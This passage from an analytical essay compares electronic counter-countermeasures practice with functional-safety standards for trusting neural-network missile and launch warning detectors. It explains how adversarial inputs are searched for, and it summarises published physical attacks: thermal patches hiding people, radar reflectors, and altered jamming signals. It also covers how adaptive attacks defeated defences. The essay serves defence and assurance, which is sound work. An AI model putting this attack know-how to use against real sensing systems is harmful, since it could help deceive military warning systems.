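This division saves each group of specialists from doing the other's work, but both can easily leave out sensor deception. Safety engineers may leave it to security engineers because it is deliberate, while security engineers may overlook it because the attacker doesn't break into any system. A good threat analysis could still include it if someone on the team knew to ask about it.

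ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, comes closer to the problem of a sensor that works as designed and still misreads the scene. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun dazzling a camera, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse. An equivalent for missile warners would cover a sunlit cloud that looks like a launch. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so it is not designed to deal with someone who arranges the scene to deceive the sensor.

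### The additions for AI

Standards bodies are now extending these documents to learned models. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses malicious inputs among other risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add them. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers dangerous behaviour that results from poor outputs, development errors or hardware faults in AI components. Carmakers have a separate standard for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434.

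The main aviation document on AI is ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association warned that the committees writing AI standards were considering unintentional errors but not intentional attacks, and asked them to include attacks in the first issue. It said existing rules would not fill the gap, because DO-326A, aviation's security companion to the safety standards, might help protect the software on the aircraft but not the data used to train it.

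The committee's August 2025 draft nevertheless left information security out of the first issue. By then the European half of the committee had approved a new subgroup to study it. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target for both the standard and a separate report on information security.

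The draft also limits how much can depend on a learned model. It covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, and only up to design assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. A missile warner is hard to classify because losing it does not crash the aircraft unless someone also fires a missile, so the rating depends partly on the enemy's plans.

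The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is also writing rules. It published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and a third draft of its guidance on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

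EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions it was designed for, and that its training data represent those conditions. It also lists cyber threats and misuse among the things to watch for in service. Its conference paper does not discuss deceiving a sensor through the scene it observes. Declaring an operational domain still helps the crew know when not to rely on the system, but an enemy has no reason to stay inside that domain and may look outside it for the system's weakest point.

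The draft closest to the problem is *prEN 18282*, a proposed European cybersecurity standard for AI. It covers tampering with training data and "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, but an air force could still write such a standard into a contract. However, judging by their published scopes, none of these documents requires tests against an opposing team that is free to improvise.

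### What the standards do supply

Functional safety deals with mistakes and breakdowns like those that caused the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980. It would be a mistake for a military to neglect these faults, which have already occurred, while concentrating on enemy deception that may never come.

Traceability connects each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to part of the design, and each part to a test. If the AIM-9P's developers kept these records, a reviewer could have traced the words "rejects flares" to a list of the flares tested and noticed that all of them were American and that Soviet flares were missing. The developers would still have needed a way to get Soviet flares.

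The standards also make safety claims depend on independent review. Under IEC 61508, a developer who drops the independent assessor can no longer properly claim the integrity level. By contrast, the Pentagon's testing office lost more than half its staff while the weapons programmes it oversaw kept their status. The civil arrangement has a weakness, since the developer usually pays the assessor, but it at least makes a missing review visible.

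Controlling changes matters even more for a learned detector than for ordinary software. Safety engineers must work out what each modification could affect and repeat the relevant checks. A one-line correction to a program may require only a few checks, but retraining a detector usually requires repeating all of them. This takes a lot of work, but it stops a team from applying old test results to a detector that has since changed.

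Consequence analysis is probably the part of these standards most useful against an enemy. A note in IEC 61508 advises engineers to consider whether a safety function could create a new hazard by operating, including when it operates for no good reason. For a missile warner, they would ask what happens if it releases all its flares at a false target and a real missile follows. For strategic warning, they would ask how far an alarm can go before a person has to confirm it. These questions apply whatever caused the false alarm. An aircraft that keeps some flares in reserve will still have them whether a city fire or an enemy's lamp triggered the first release.

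## What attacks on learned detectors have shown

Public information about learned models in missile warning is scarce. Researchers have published much more about attacks on related models, such as networks that detect people in thermal images or identify types of radar jamming.

### Learned models in missile warning

The clearest public example of a neural network in a missile approach warner is the Civil Aircraft Missile Protection System (CAMPS), which the Swedish company Saab developed in the mid-2000s against shoulder-launched missiles. According to The Engineer, four ultraviolet sensors cover all directions, and a neural network classifies each tracked object as a real threat or not. A processor then estimates when the missile will arrive and releases decoys. Goran Karlstrom of Saab claimed a 99 per cent detection rate in tests, but the article gives no false-alarm rate and mentions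 no attempt to deceive the sensors.

Karlstrom also said the system would learn over time what was a threat. He may have meant only training before delivery, since Saab planned to calibrate the network with the sensors on a Boeing 737. If the network kept learning in service, every flight could change the detector that testers had approved.

Saab tested CAMPS on an Embraer 120 airliner in 2007 and said the operator could be using it by mid-2008. AIN (2008), an aviation news service, expected the launch customer to receive the system in late 2008. These reports do not show whether the delivered version relied on the neural network.

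*Neural network approaches for multi-spectral missile discrimination* (Altinigneli and Gadaleta, 2008) presents two networks that use several bands of the spectrum to separate missiles from other objects. One receives a summary of how an object's measurements change over time, while the other receives the measurements as they arrive and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Altinigneli and Gadaleta tested both on simulated missiles laid over recorded backgrounds. Because only the backgrounds were real, this is probably a better test of false alarms than of misses.

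Researchers have also built many networks to find small, faint targets in infrared images. The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes one from 2019 that divides its work between reducing misses and reducing false alarms. The survey calls such networks adversarial because their training sets two networks against each other, not because anyone tested them against an enemy.

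In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to cover space and missile threats. According to Military Times, the software should combine satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Some alerts could go straight into automated systems. Bids were due on 24 September, so the system is not yet in service.

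Bidders should show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems, but the article mentions no requirement to resist deception. The software would combine data from separate sensors, the stage at which false data entered NORAD's computers in 1979.

No official public document seems to confirm that any fielded military warner or strategic warning system uses a learned model to determine what counts as a missile. Governments would probably keep that secret, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

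### Searching for the worst allowed change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. Finding one is a search problem. Let *x* be a recording, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

maximum of L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in Δ

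where Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Training is a similar search in the opposite direction. It adjusts the model's settings to reduce the loss on fixed recordings, whereas an attack keeps the settings fixed and adjusts the recording to increase the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore use ordinary training software, which calculates how the loss responds to a change in each pixel.

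Many small changes can add up to a large error. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels, measured from 0 to 1, by either +0.01 or −0.01, and declares a missile if the total exceeds a threshold. For one missile, the total is 1 above the threshold. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and the detector misses the missile.

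Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundredth as much as chosen changes do. A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that this detector was robust. Real networks are more complicated, but they show the same gap between random and chosen changes.

The set Δ defines what the enemy can do, so choosing it means choosing a threat model. A set that allows a 2 per cent change to every pixel describes an enemy who can alter the data between the sensor and the processor. An enemy outside the aircraft can't adjust single pixels but can put a flare in view, which changes a few pixels greatly. A detector could resist every change in the 2 per cent set and still follow the flare. When a developer claims that a model is robust, a buyer should ask which changes the claim covers.

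The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them but can train a substitute model, find an input that deceives it and try the same input on the real model. Researchers call this transfer, and it often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

A physical attacker also cannot know the exact distance, angle or noise level in advance. Researchers therefore often maximise the average loss over many random conditions:

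maximum of E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)], with δ in Δ

Here *T* is a random distortion, such as a delay or a change of angle, and E is the average over all of them. The search favours changes that still work under those distortions, though they may fail under conditions the researchers left out.

### Hiding people from infrared detectors

Most published physical attacks on infrared detectors are meant to make them miss people or vehicles. The overview in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that early attacks used powered heat sources, such as light bulbs, and later ones used materials that need no power. It concludes that a practical attack must work on many different targets and survive movement and bending, which existing methods do not fully achieve.

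*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one of the latest trials, published in October, tested a patch that changes how strongly different parts of a person's upper body seem to radiate heat. The team designed it with full access to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. On digital images the patch hid 81 per cent of people from YOLOv5, while a random patch hid only 5 per cent. Across seven detectors the success rate ranged from 24 to 86 per cent, so a result for one detector does not reliably predict the result for another.

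The team then tested physical patches on people. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7 per cent of people standing 2 to 8 metres away. With one, it missed 94 per cent indoors, 82 per cent against vegetation and 53 per cent against city buildings. Patterns designed for a particular background hid more people, 91 per cent among vegetation and 80 per cent in the city, but the vegetation pattern hid only 31 per cent in the city.

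An enemy might therefore want to switch patterns, and the team built a device that does so electrically. It hid 82 per cent of people in the field and 56 per cent in the city, fewer than the fixed patches designed for each place. The abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55 per cent for the switchable patches, but the results tables do not include that figure.

The device's results may also rest on few images. Its percentages would fit whole-number counts out of 51 images in the field and 48 in the city. If those were the sample sizes, the city figure of 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, roughly its lead over the 42 per cent the device achieved there with the wrong pattern.

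Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) describes the evaluation methods in earlier work as inconsistent. Detection thresholds, for example, can differ between studies. Chen and colleagues counted a person as found if the detector's confidence reached 0.3. With a lower threshold, the same patch would have hidden fewer people, though the detector would probably have raised more false alarms.

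These results do not carry over directly to a missile approach warner. The trials used long-wave infrared (8 to 14 micrometres) images of people at close range, so a pattern on the body covered many pixels. A distant missile may fill only one pixel, in which case no pattern on it would be visible. An enemy would have to change something the warner can measure, such as the source's colour, its motion or how its brightness changes. Still, the trials show that a physical object can exploit a detector's learned rule, and that its success depends heavily on the background.

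### Misleading radar classifiers

Published attacks on learned radar models are further from battlefield conditions. Some target synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground. Classifiers then identify the vehicles in the picture. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect of placing metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. The simulated attacker knew the classifier but not the direction from which the radar would view the vehicle.

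With four reflectors in positions that a computer search had chosen, the classifier misidentified the vehicle in 69.1 per cent of images. With random positions that gave the same all-round coverage, the error rate was 7.4 per cent, so the reflectors' brightness alone explains little of the effect. In chosen positions, three reflectors produced an error rate of 40.7 per cent, and eight produced 82.2 per cent.

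A single reflector deceived the classifier in up to 99.2 per cent of cases when the attacker knew the radar's exact viewing angle, although the researchers tested each design on the same image they had used to create it. Success fell to 47.3 per cent when the angle could be wrong by up to 45 degrees. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew the angle, which made the attack look easier than it would be in practice.

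The study was entirely simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar. The simulation left out shadows and the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. On a real vehicle, reflectors in the chosen positions might block a sensor or a moving part.

Jamming-recognition networks are closer to ECCM. They identify the kind of jamming a radar faces so that the radar can choose a suitable response. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that recognises three kinds of jamming: noise on the radar's frequency, false targets at the wrong range and dense clusters of false targets. It was right 95.45 per cent of the time on simulated signals. A second learned model used its output to select a response, such as changing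 frequency to counter noise. The team did not test a deliberate attack on the network. If an enemy could make it misclassify noise as false targets, the radar might choose the wrong response.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) tested that possibility in simulation on nine networks, each of which identified ten kinds of jamming with more than 98 per cent accuracy. The attacker changed the jamming signal slightly, by at most 5 per cent of the largest amplitude the network accepts. The attacker could not see inside the target network, so had to design the change on a substitute network.

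The team used each network in turn as the substitute and tested the resulting signals on the other eight. On average, 67 per cent of the altered signals deceived the target, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. When the attacker had the target network itself, the average was 85 per cent. Transfer depended on the designs of the two networks, succeeding in 77 per cent of cases between one pair of network families but only 43 per cent between another.

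The altered jamming kept its original effect, since the strongest false target lost no power in the simulated receiver. An enemy could therefore deceive the radar and mislead its recognition network with the same transmission. But the change raised the background noise after processing by 5.8 decibels, to nearly four times its previous level. Xing and colleagues consider this increase acceptable for a constant-false-alarm-rate receiver, which would raise its threshold to match. Operators who could see the threshold rise might suspect something, although they would not know how much noise the original jamming would have produced.

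The results also depend on favourable conditions. All the signals were simulated, with nothing transmitted over the air, and the networks apparently learned from the same data set, which a real enemy might not have. Simulated delays and phase shifts did not weaken the attack, but the researchers tested those on 256 signals they had already selected because they worked. Designing each altered signal took about 0.8 seconds, while a jammer may need to respond within microseconds.

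### Why many published defences failed

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled examples of attacks to the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) adapts this to infrared detectors, whose robustness it describes as limited. Like a library of known jammers, the training data can contain only attacks that developers know how to produce.

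Researchers often tested new defences against older attacks, which made the defences look stronger than they were. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them got much of their apparent strength from hiding the information that an attacker's software uses to decide how to change each pixel. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

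Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the attacker's software detects no effect from small changes and stops searching. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it during the search, then check that the result still works with the rounding in place. This is an adaptive attack, because it takes the defence into account. A jammer designer does the same when adding a cover pulse to beat a leading-edge tracker.

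By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry still defeated thirteen recently published defences. No single attack worked on all of them, so the team had to study each defence and design an attack to suit it, which a standard set of tests cannot do.

Even with a good set of attacks, testers can underestimate a detector's vulnerability if they average the results. Suppose one attack defeats a detector on 20 per cent of recordings and another defeats it on a different 25 per cent. The average success rate is 22.5 per cent, but an enemy who can choose the right attack for each recording will succeed on 45 per cent. Testers should count a recording as safe only if every attack fails on it.

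A defence's score against one attack may not predict how well it handles another. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an attack that existing defences could not stop, then proposes a way to detect it with an F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure, of up to 99 per cent. The researchers designed this defence specifically for their attack, so the score does not measure how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

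Measured accuracy under attack has improved, but it remains well below accuracy without an attack. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best model correctly classified about 74 per cent of a standard set of small colour photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3 per cent of its range, compared with about 94 per cent without an attack. That was one of the best published results on the most heavily studied problem of its kind. Infrared detection has had no comparable agreed test, and a missile-warning detector would face much larger changes than 3 per cent.

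### What randomised smoothing guarantees

An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker did not try hard enough, so some researchers have looked for mathematical proof that no attack within a certain set can succeed. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a widely used guarantee in 2019.

The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of each copy, and takes the model's most common answer. Let *p*_A be the probability of that answer and *p*_B the probability of the next most common. No change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the system's answer, where

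R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01, then *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because a change that is small compared with the noise leaves the noisy copies largely unchanged. A change of size *d* can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) by at most *d*/*σ* and raise Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) by at most the same amount. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could cut the leading answer's share from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent at worst. The guarantee ends at a change of size 1.16, where the two answers could be tied.

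The system has to estimate these probabilities by running the model on many noisy copies. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p*_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when there are only two possible answers. If it gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to about 1.9. A missile approach warner would have to run the model on all the copies within its few seconds of warning time.

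The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the pixel changes. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 0.012 to every pixel, or roughly 1 per cent of the range from black to white. A decoy makes a much larger change. If a flare fills 25 pixels and brightens each by 0.8, the size of the change is √25 × 0.8 = 4, more than three times the guaranteed radius. To extend the guarantee to the flare with the same probabilities, *σ* would have to be about 1.7. The noise would then be larger than the whole range of brightness and would hide almost any missile.

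Small targets also limit how large a guaranteed radius can be. If a distant missile adds 0.3 to the brightness of one pixel, the images with and without the missile differ by only 0.3. If a detector classifies both correctly, their guaranteed radii cannot add up to more than 0.3, because some image between them would have to count as both "missile" and "no missile". A large radius in this case would mean that the detector could not detect the missile. Combining 100 images of the missile would increase the difference to 3, but a warner may not have time to collect them.

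The guarantee also covers only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If the model mistakes a flare for a missile, smoothing can guarantee that it will keep making that mistake when the flare's image changes slightly. Researchers have derived guarantees for some other kinds of change, such as patches of limited size. But each guarantee requires a mathematical description of the allowed changes, and nobody can write one that covers every decoy an enemy might build.

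### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on deception of learned models. It launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks that researchers had defined beforehand (DARPA, 2019). The programme description, DARPA's *GARD*, adds that attacks were getting better at beating defences while requiring less knowledge of the model.

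GARD's best-documented public results are tools. One is Armory, a testbed that lets researchers repeat the same attacks on different defences and change the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library of attacks and defences that GARD extended. By March 2024 DARPA had handed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

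These tools make it easier to check a developer's claims. But someone still has to study the particular defence to design an adaptive attack, as the failures of 2018 and 2020 showed. The handover does not show how well any military detector resists deception.

The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test systems that the forces use. According to DARPA, researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or under well-controlled physical conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems are largely unknown. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in an interview with DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield.

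SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to fill this gap. DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will give the team different amounts of information about its targets to see how much access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors. The test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser ranging, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the work starts with a four-month planning stage, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises that will set baseline scores for attackers and defenders.

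SABER is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so its part should last into 2028. No robustness results seem to be public yet, and the test systems DARPA has named are not missile-warning systems.

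### What carries over from ECCM

The ECCM principle of relying on features that are hard to imitate also applies to learned detectors. An attacker who can alter pixels directly has far more freedom than one who must build an object and put it in front of a sensor. Chen and colleagues' general-purpose patch lost nearly half its effect in a city compared with an indoor room, and Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors worked much less well when the attacker didn't know the viewing angle.

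Designers can make an attack harder still by limiting what the model receives. Altinigneli and Gadaleta's networks used measured features of each object instead of a whole image. If a warner's model received only a source's colour ratio, bearing and rate of brightening, an enemy would have to change those physical quantities and could not exploit an accidental pattern in the background. However, the model would lose some information that might have improved its ordinary performance.

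Cross-checks between sensors also carry over to learned detectors, if the sensors rely on different physics. A patch that hides a person's heat need not change the radar echo. Two cameras provide a weaker check, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier patches that aimed to deceive visible-light and thermal detectors together. Two networks that use the same sensor provide an even weaker one. In Xing and colleagues' trials, a signal altered to deceive one network deceived another about two-thirds of the time.

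For the check to work, the decisions based on each sensor's data must also stay separate. If one network takes in both infrared and radar data and gives a single answer, the enemy can search for a combination of signals that defeats it. The network may have learned to rely mostly on the infrared, in which case the radar provides little protection. Its designers would have to test for this, for example by giving it conflicting data from the two sensors.

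ECCM engineers knew which feature their device relied on because they had chosen it, as the designers of Würzlaus chose speed. But the builders of a learned detector may find this out only after an attack succeeds, and ordinary tests may give no sign of it. A tester who scattered reflectors at random around Lemeire and colleagues' vehicle would have seen few failures and had no reason to expect that deliberately chosen positions would cause many.

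The enemy doesn't need to understand the feature either, because a computer can do the searching. Lemeire and colleagues' program tried about 2,400 arrangements of reflectors in each search. By contrast, about five years passed between Lindemann's suggestion of foil and the first British trial. A modern enemy would still have to build the best candidates and test them against real equipment, but could discard thousands of poor ideas without building them.

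Defenders can run the same search before the enemy does and repeat it each time they retrain the detector, though the Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not clearly require this. Like any simulated test, the search would cover only the decoys in the simulator. If the AIM-9P's designers had run such a search, their simulator might have included only American flares.

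## The two approaches applied to one learned warning detector

The example in this section is an invented satellite that records an infrared image of one region every second. Software tracks each bright source for 30 seconds, and a neural network computes a score from the source's changing brightness and position. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends a launch report to a command centre, where operators compare it with radar data. The developers trained the network on real launches, simulated launches, fires and sunlit clouds.

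An air force has to decide whether to rely on this detector. The table shows how ECCM engineers and functional-safety engineers would each try to justify relying on it. The targets in the table are invented too.

| | ECCM practice | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An enemy on the threat list, who knows the design, succeeds in no more than a stated share of attempts to fake or hide a launch | In the declared operating conditions, the detector misses at most 1 launch in 1,000 and raises less than one false report a year |
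| Evidence | Trials against imitated launches and jamming, then attacks by a team free to improvise | A hazard analysis, a test for every requirement, results on withheld recordings, hardware failure rates |
| Who checks | A military test office with access to secret intelligence | An assessor independent of the developers |
| How long it stays valid | Until the enemy or the detector changes | Until the detector, its use or its operating conditions change |
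| Sensor fault | Testers look for it only if an enemy could cause it | Engineers list the possible faults and test the response to each |
| Unfamiliar natural source | Testers find it only if it resembles something they tried as a decoy | Engineers cover it if they foresaw it, and otherwise it lies outside the declared conditions |
| Deliberate imitation | The main subject of the tests | A foreseeable hazard, but with no required test against an enemy who adapts |

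### Three events

Suppose one element of the satellite's sensor sticks at a high reading. The bright spot it produces stays in the same place in every image, but the satellite's view drifts slowly over the ground, and when the software corrects for the drift, the spot appears to move. If each element covers 1 km of ground and the view drifts by one element a second, the spot appears to move at 1 km a second, as a missile might. A network trained only on recordings from a healthy sensor may well classify it as a missile.

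A safety engineer would find this problem by listing the ways each part can fail and feeding each failure into the software. A team playing the enemy might never test a stuck element, because someone on the ground could cause one only by damaging the sensor with a laser.

The unfamiliar natural source could be sunlight on high clouds, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If controllers moved the satellite to a position where it sees reflections at angles missing from the recordings, safety engineers would treat the move as a change in operating conditions and repeat their checks first. That works only for changes somebody notices, and a burst gas pipeline can produce a strong signal without any change to the satellite. The ECCM testers' computer search for anything that scores highly might find the reflection if the simulator included sunlit clouds, although the testers would not be looking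 for natural sources specifically.

Safety engineers and ECCM engineers would both list a deliberate imitation, but they would handle it differently. Safety engineers would want to know how often it happens, which nobody can tell them. ECCM engineers would build imitations and test them on the detector. If one imitation fails in all of 30 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that it works less than about 10 per cent of the time. They would still know almost nothing about imitations they had not thought of.

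### The case for the adversarial tradition

On one view, ECCM gives better grounds for trusting the detector because it is the only one of the two approaches that involves identifying the enemy and testing against him. This view is a reconstruction from ECCM practice, not a particular author's stated position.

The best argument for testing against a determined enemy first, when time is limited, is that a detector that resists an enemy may also resist natural causes of false reports. A search for the worst input can cover more than a sample of ordinary ones. If testers could show that no scene in some large set causes a false report, every fire, cloud and reflection in that set would be safe, whatever produced it. But a network could pass a million natural scenes and still fail on the one an enemy builds.

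This is right about proof, but a test falls short of proof, because a team that searches for six months without success has shown only that it did not succeed. The set also omits stuck sensor elements, unless someone adds them, and false data that enters at the command centre, which never passes through the satellite's telescope. Imitation launches staged in front of the satellites would not have exposed the stray training or test data behind the American false warning of 1979, or the faulty chip behind the one in 1980.

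One could reply that such a team's task was too narrow. A team told to get a false attack onto NORAD's screens by any route would look for a recording of a simulated attack among the first things it tried. That reply works for the 1979 false alarm but is much weaker for the one in 1980, because a chip failed by chance and no attacker would plan around that.

The word "alone" is also too strong, because IEC 61508 already mentions malevolent action and British military policy now goes further. But a safety team can add an enemy to its list of hazards in an afternoon, and if it stopped there, it would have little evidence about how the detector responds to imitations of a missile. Testing for that requires decoys, ranges and skilled people.

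Designers who follow ECCM practice can also prepare for the wrong threat. If Manclark's account is accurate, the AIM-9P's developers tested it against flares, yet the missile they fielded still followed Soviet flares. Strategic sensors have almost no combat record that could reveal such a mistake, and the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost more than half its civilian staff. ECCM practice is therefore a reason to trust this detector only if someone with good intelligence on the adversary has actually carried out the tests.

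### The case for functional safety

The opposite view is that ECCM was developed in combat, where partial success is useful, and that nuclear warning needs something stricter. This view, also a reconstruction, rests on three objections to ECCM, which are that it tolerates failure, has no stopping rule and is secret. It also rests on one positive argument, which is stronger than any of the objections.

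In air combat, a sensor that rejects 95 per cent of imitations is superb. In strategic warning, an enemy who made ten independent attempts against it would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and one might be enough. The customer could require a rejection rate of 99.9 per cent, which would reduce that chance to about 1 per cent, but demonstrating that rate for a single kind of imitation would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. ECCM usually aims to make deception too expensive, which is less reassuring here because a government preparing for nuclear war might pay almost anything.

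The complaint is that ECCM has no obvious stopping rule, because the next deception might always work. Safety engineers, by contrast, can say in advance how much evidence is enough. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that natural scenes cause less than one false report a year, the developers need three years of held-out images without a false report.

Littlewood and colleagues' idea of measuring an attacker's effort offers a partial answer. In the simplest version, each week of work has the same chance of producing a successful imitation. If an opposing team works for *T* weeks and fails, the air force can be 95 per cent confident that success takes at least *T*/3 weeks on average. For a 90 per cent chance of withstanding *e* weeks of enemy work, that average has to be about 9.5*e*. The team must therefore fail for

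*T* ≈ 3 × 9.5*e* ≈ 28*e*

Against an enemy who works for 50 weeks, the air force would need about 1,400 weeks of failed attacks, which would take one team 27 years. Accepting an even chance instead of 90 per cent cuts this to about four years. So a stopping rule is possible, but the air force could hardly test for long enough to reach it. The rule also assumes that the team is as good as the enemy, and Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks follow such a simple curve.

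The secrecy of ECCM evidence is a weaker objection. Companies also keep safety evidence confidential, and a military assessor with the right clearance can examine secret trials, so the evidence can be checked independently, though not by the public.

Functional safety's positive argument is that engineers can limit the harm from a wrong output without knowing what caused it. If no launch report can start a retaliation by itself, the air force has some protection against a stuck element, a sunlit cloud and an enemy's trick alike. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, builds this idea into a rule for how thoroughly a programme must check its software. (GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as the current one.)

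The standard combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The scale for control runs from 1, where the software acts with no chance for anyone to step in, to 5, where it has no effect on safety. The standard does not use a probability that the software will fail, on the grounds that past data cannot supply one.

If radar and other independent sources back up the detector, it probably belongs in category 3. Because a catastrophic accident is possible, its developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture and design and carry out in-depth safety tests. If the radar fails and operators have to act at once on the detector's report, it moves to category 2, and the developers must analyse the code too. Reading the code reveals little about a neural network, but the change of category is still useful because it shows that losing the radar makes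 the same detector more dangerous. A manager who skips the required work has to record the gap as a risk and get a formal decision to accept that risk.

AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* adds that hazards from AI must go through the same process. It is less clear whether an enemy's trick must too, because the standard defines a mishap as a source of "unintentional" harm and a hazard as something that could lead to an "unplanned" event. A briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, explains that "unplanned" is there to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned.

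The standard could be read as excluding deception, because an enemy plans the imitation. A safety engineer could fairly reply that the operators neither planned the imitation nor intended the deaths that followed. Both readings are reasonable, so an air force that wants the standard to cover deception should say so in the contract.

The standard's severity scale is also a poor fit. Its top category starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so unless a programme gets approval for its own scale, an accidental nuclear war falls in the same category as an accident that kills one person. Limiting the effect of false reports does not address missed detections, which stricter confirmation makes more likely.

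### Putting both into one argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argue that safety and security belong in the same justification. They describe safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. A deceived launch detector involves both, because the enemy deceives it through the scene it watches and the false report endangers everyone else. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (2023), guidance from a British government security authority, agrees and calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing".

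According to a University of York guidance page on a vehicle that uses machine learning, false data could make the vehicle brake at the worst moment, such as in the middle of a junction. A fault could also make it brake there, so the hazard is the same. Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point that adding an attacker leaves the list of hazards unchanged but changes the judgement of how likely each one is to lead to an accident.

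Their tool is the assurance case, a structured document that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is about safety. The approach comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who added the warrant, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The two traditions differ in how they treat the warrant, the assumption that links evidence to claim. Suppose the evidence is three years of images without a false report, and the claim is that the coming year will bring fewer than one. The warrant is that next year will resemble the last three. That is a fair assumption about weather and forest fires, but a bad one about an enemy, who may have spent those years preparing. A table of test results would look the same in both cases, but a reviewer who has to read the warrant can see that it fails for the enemy.

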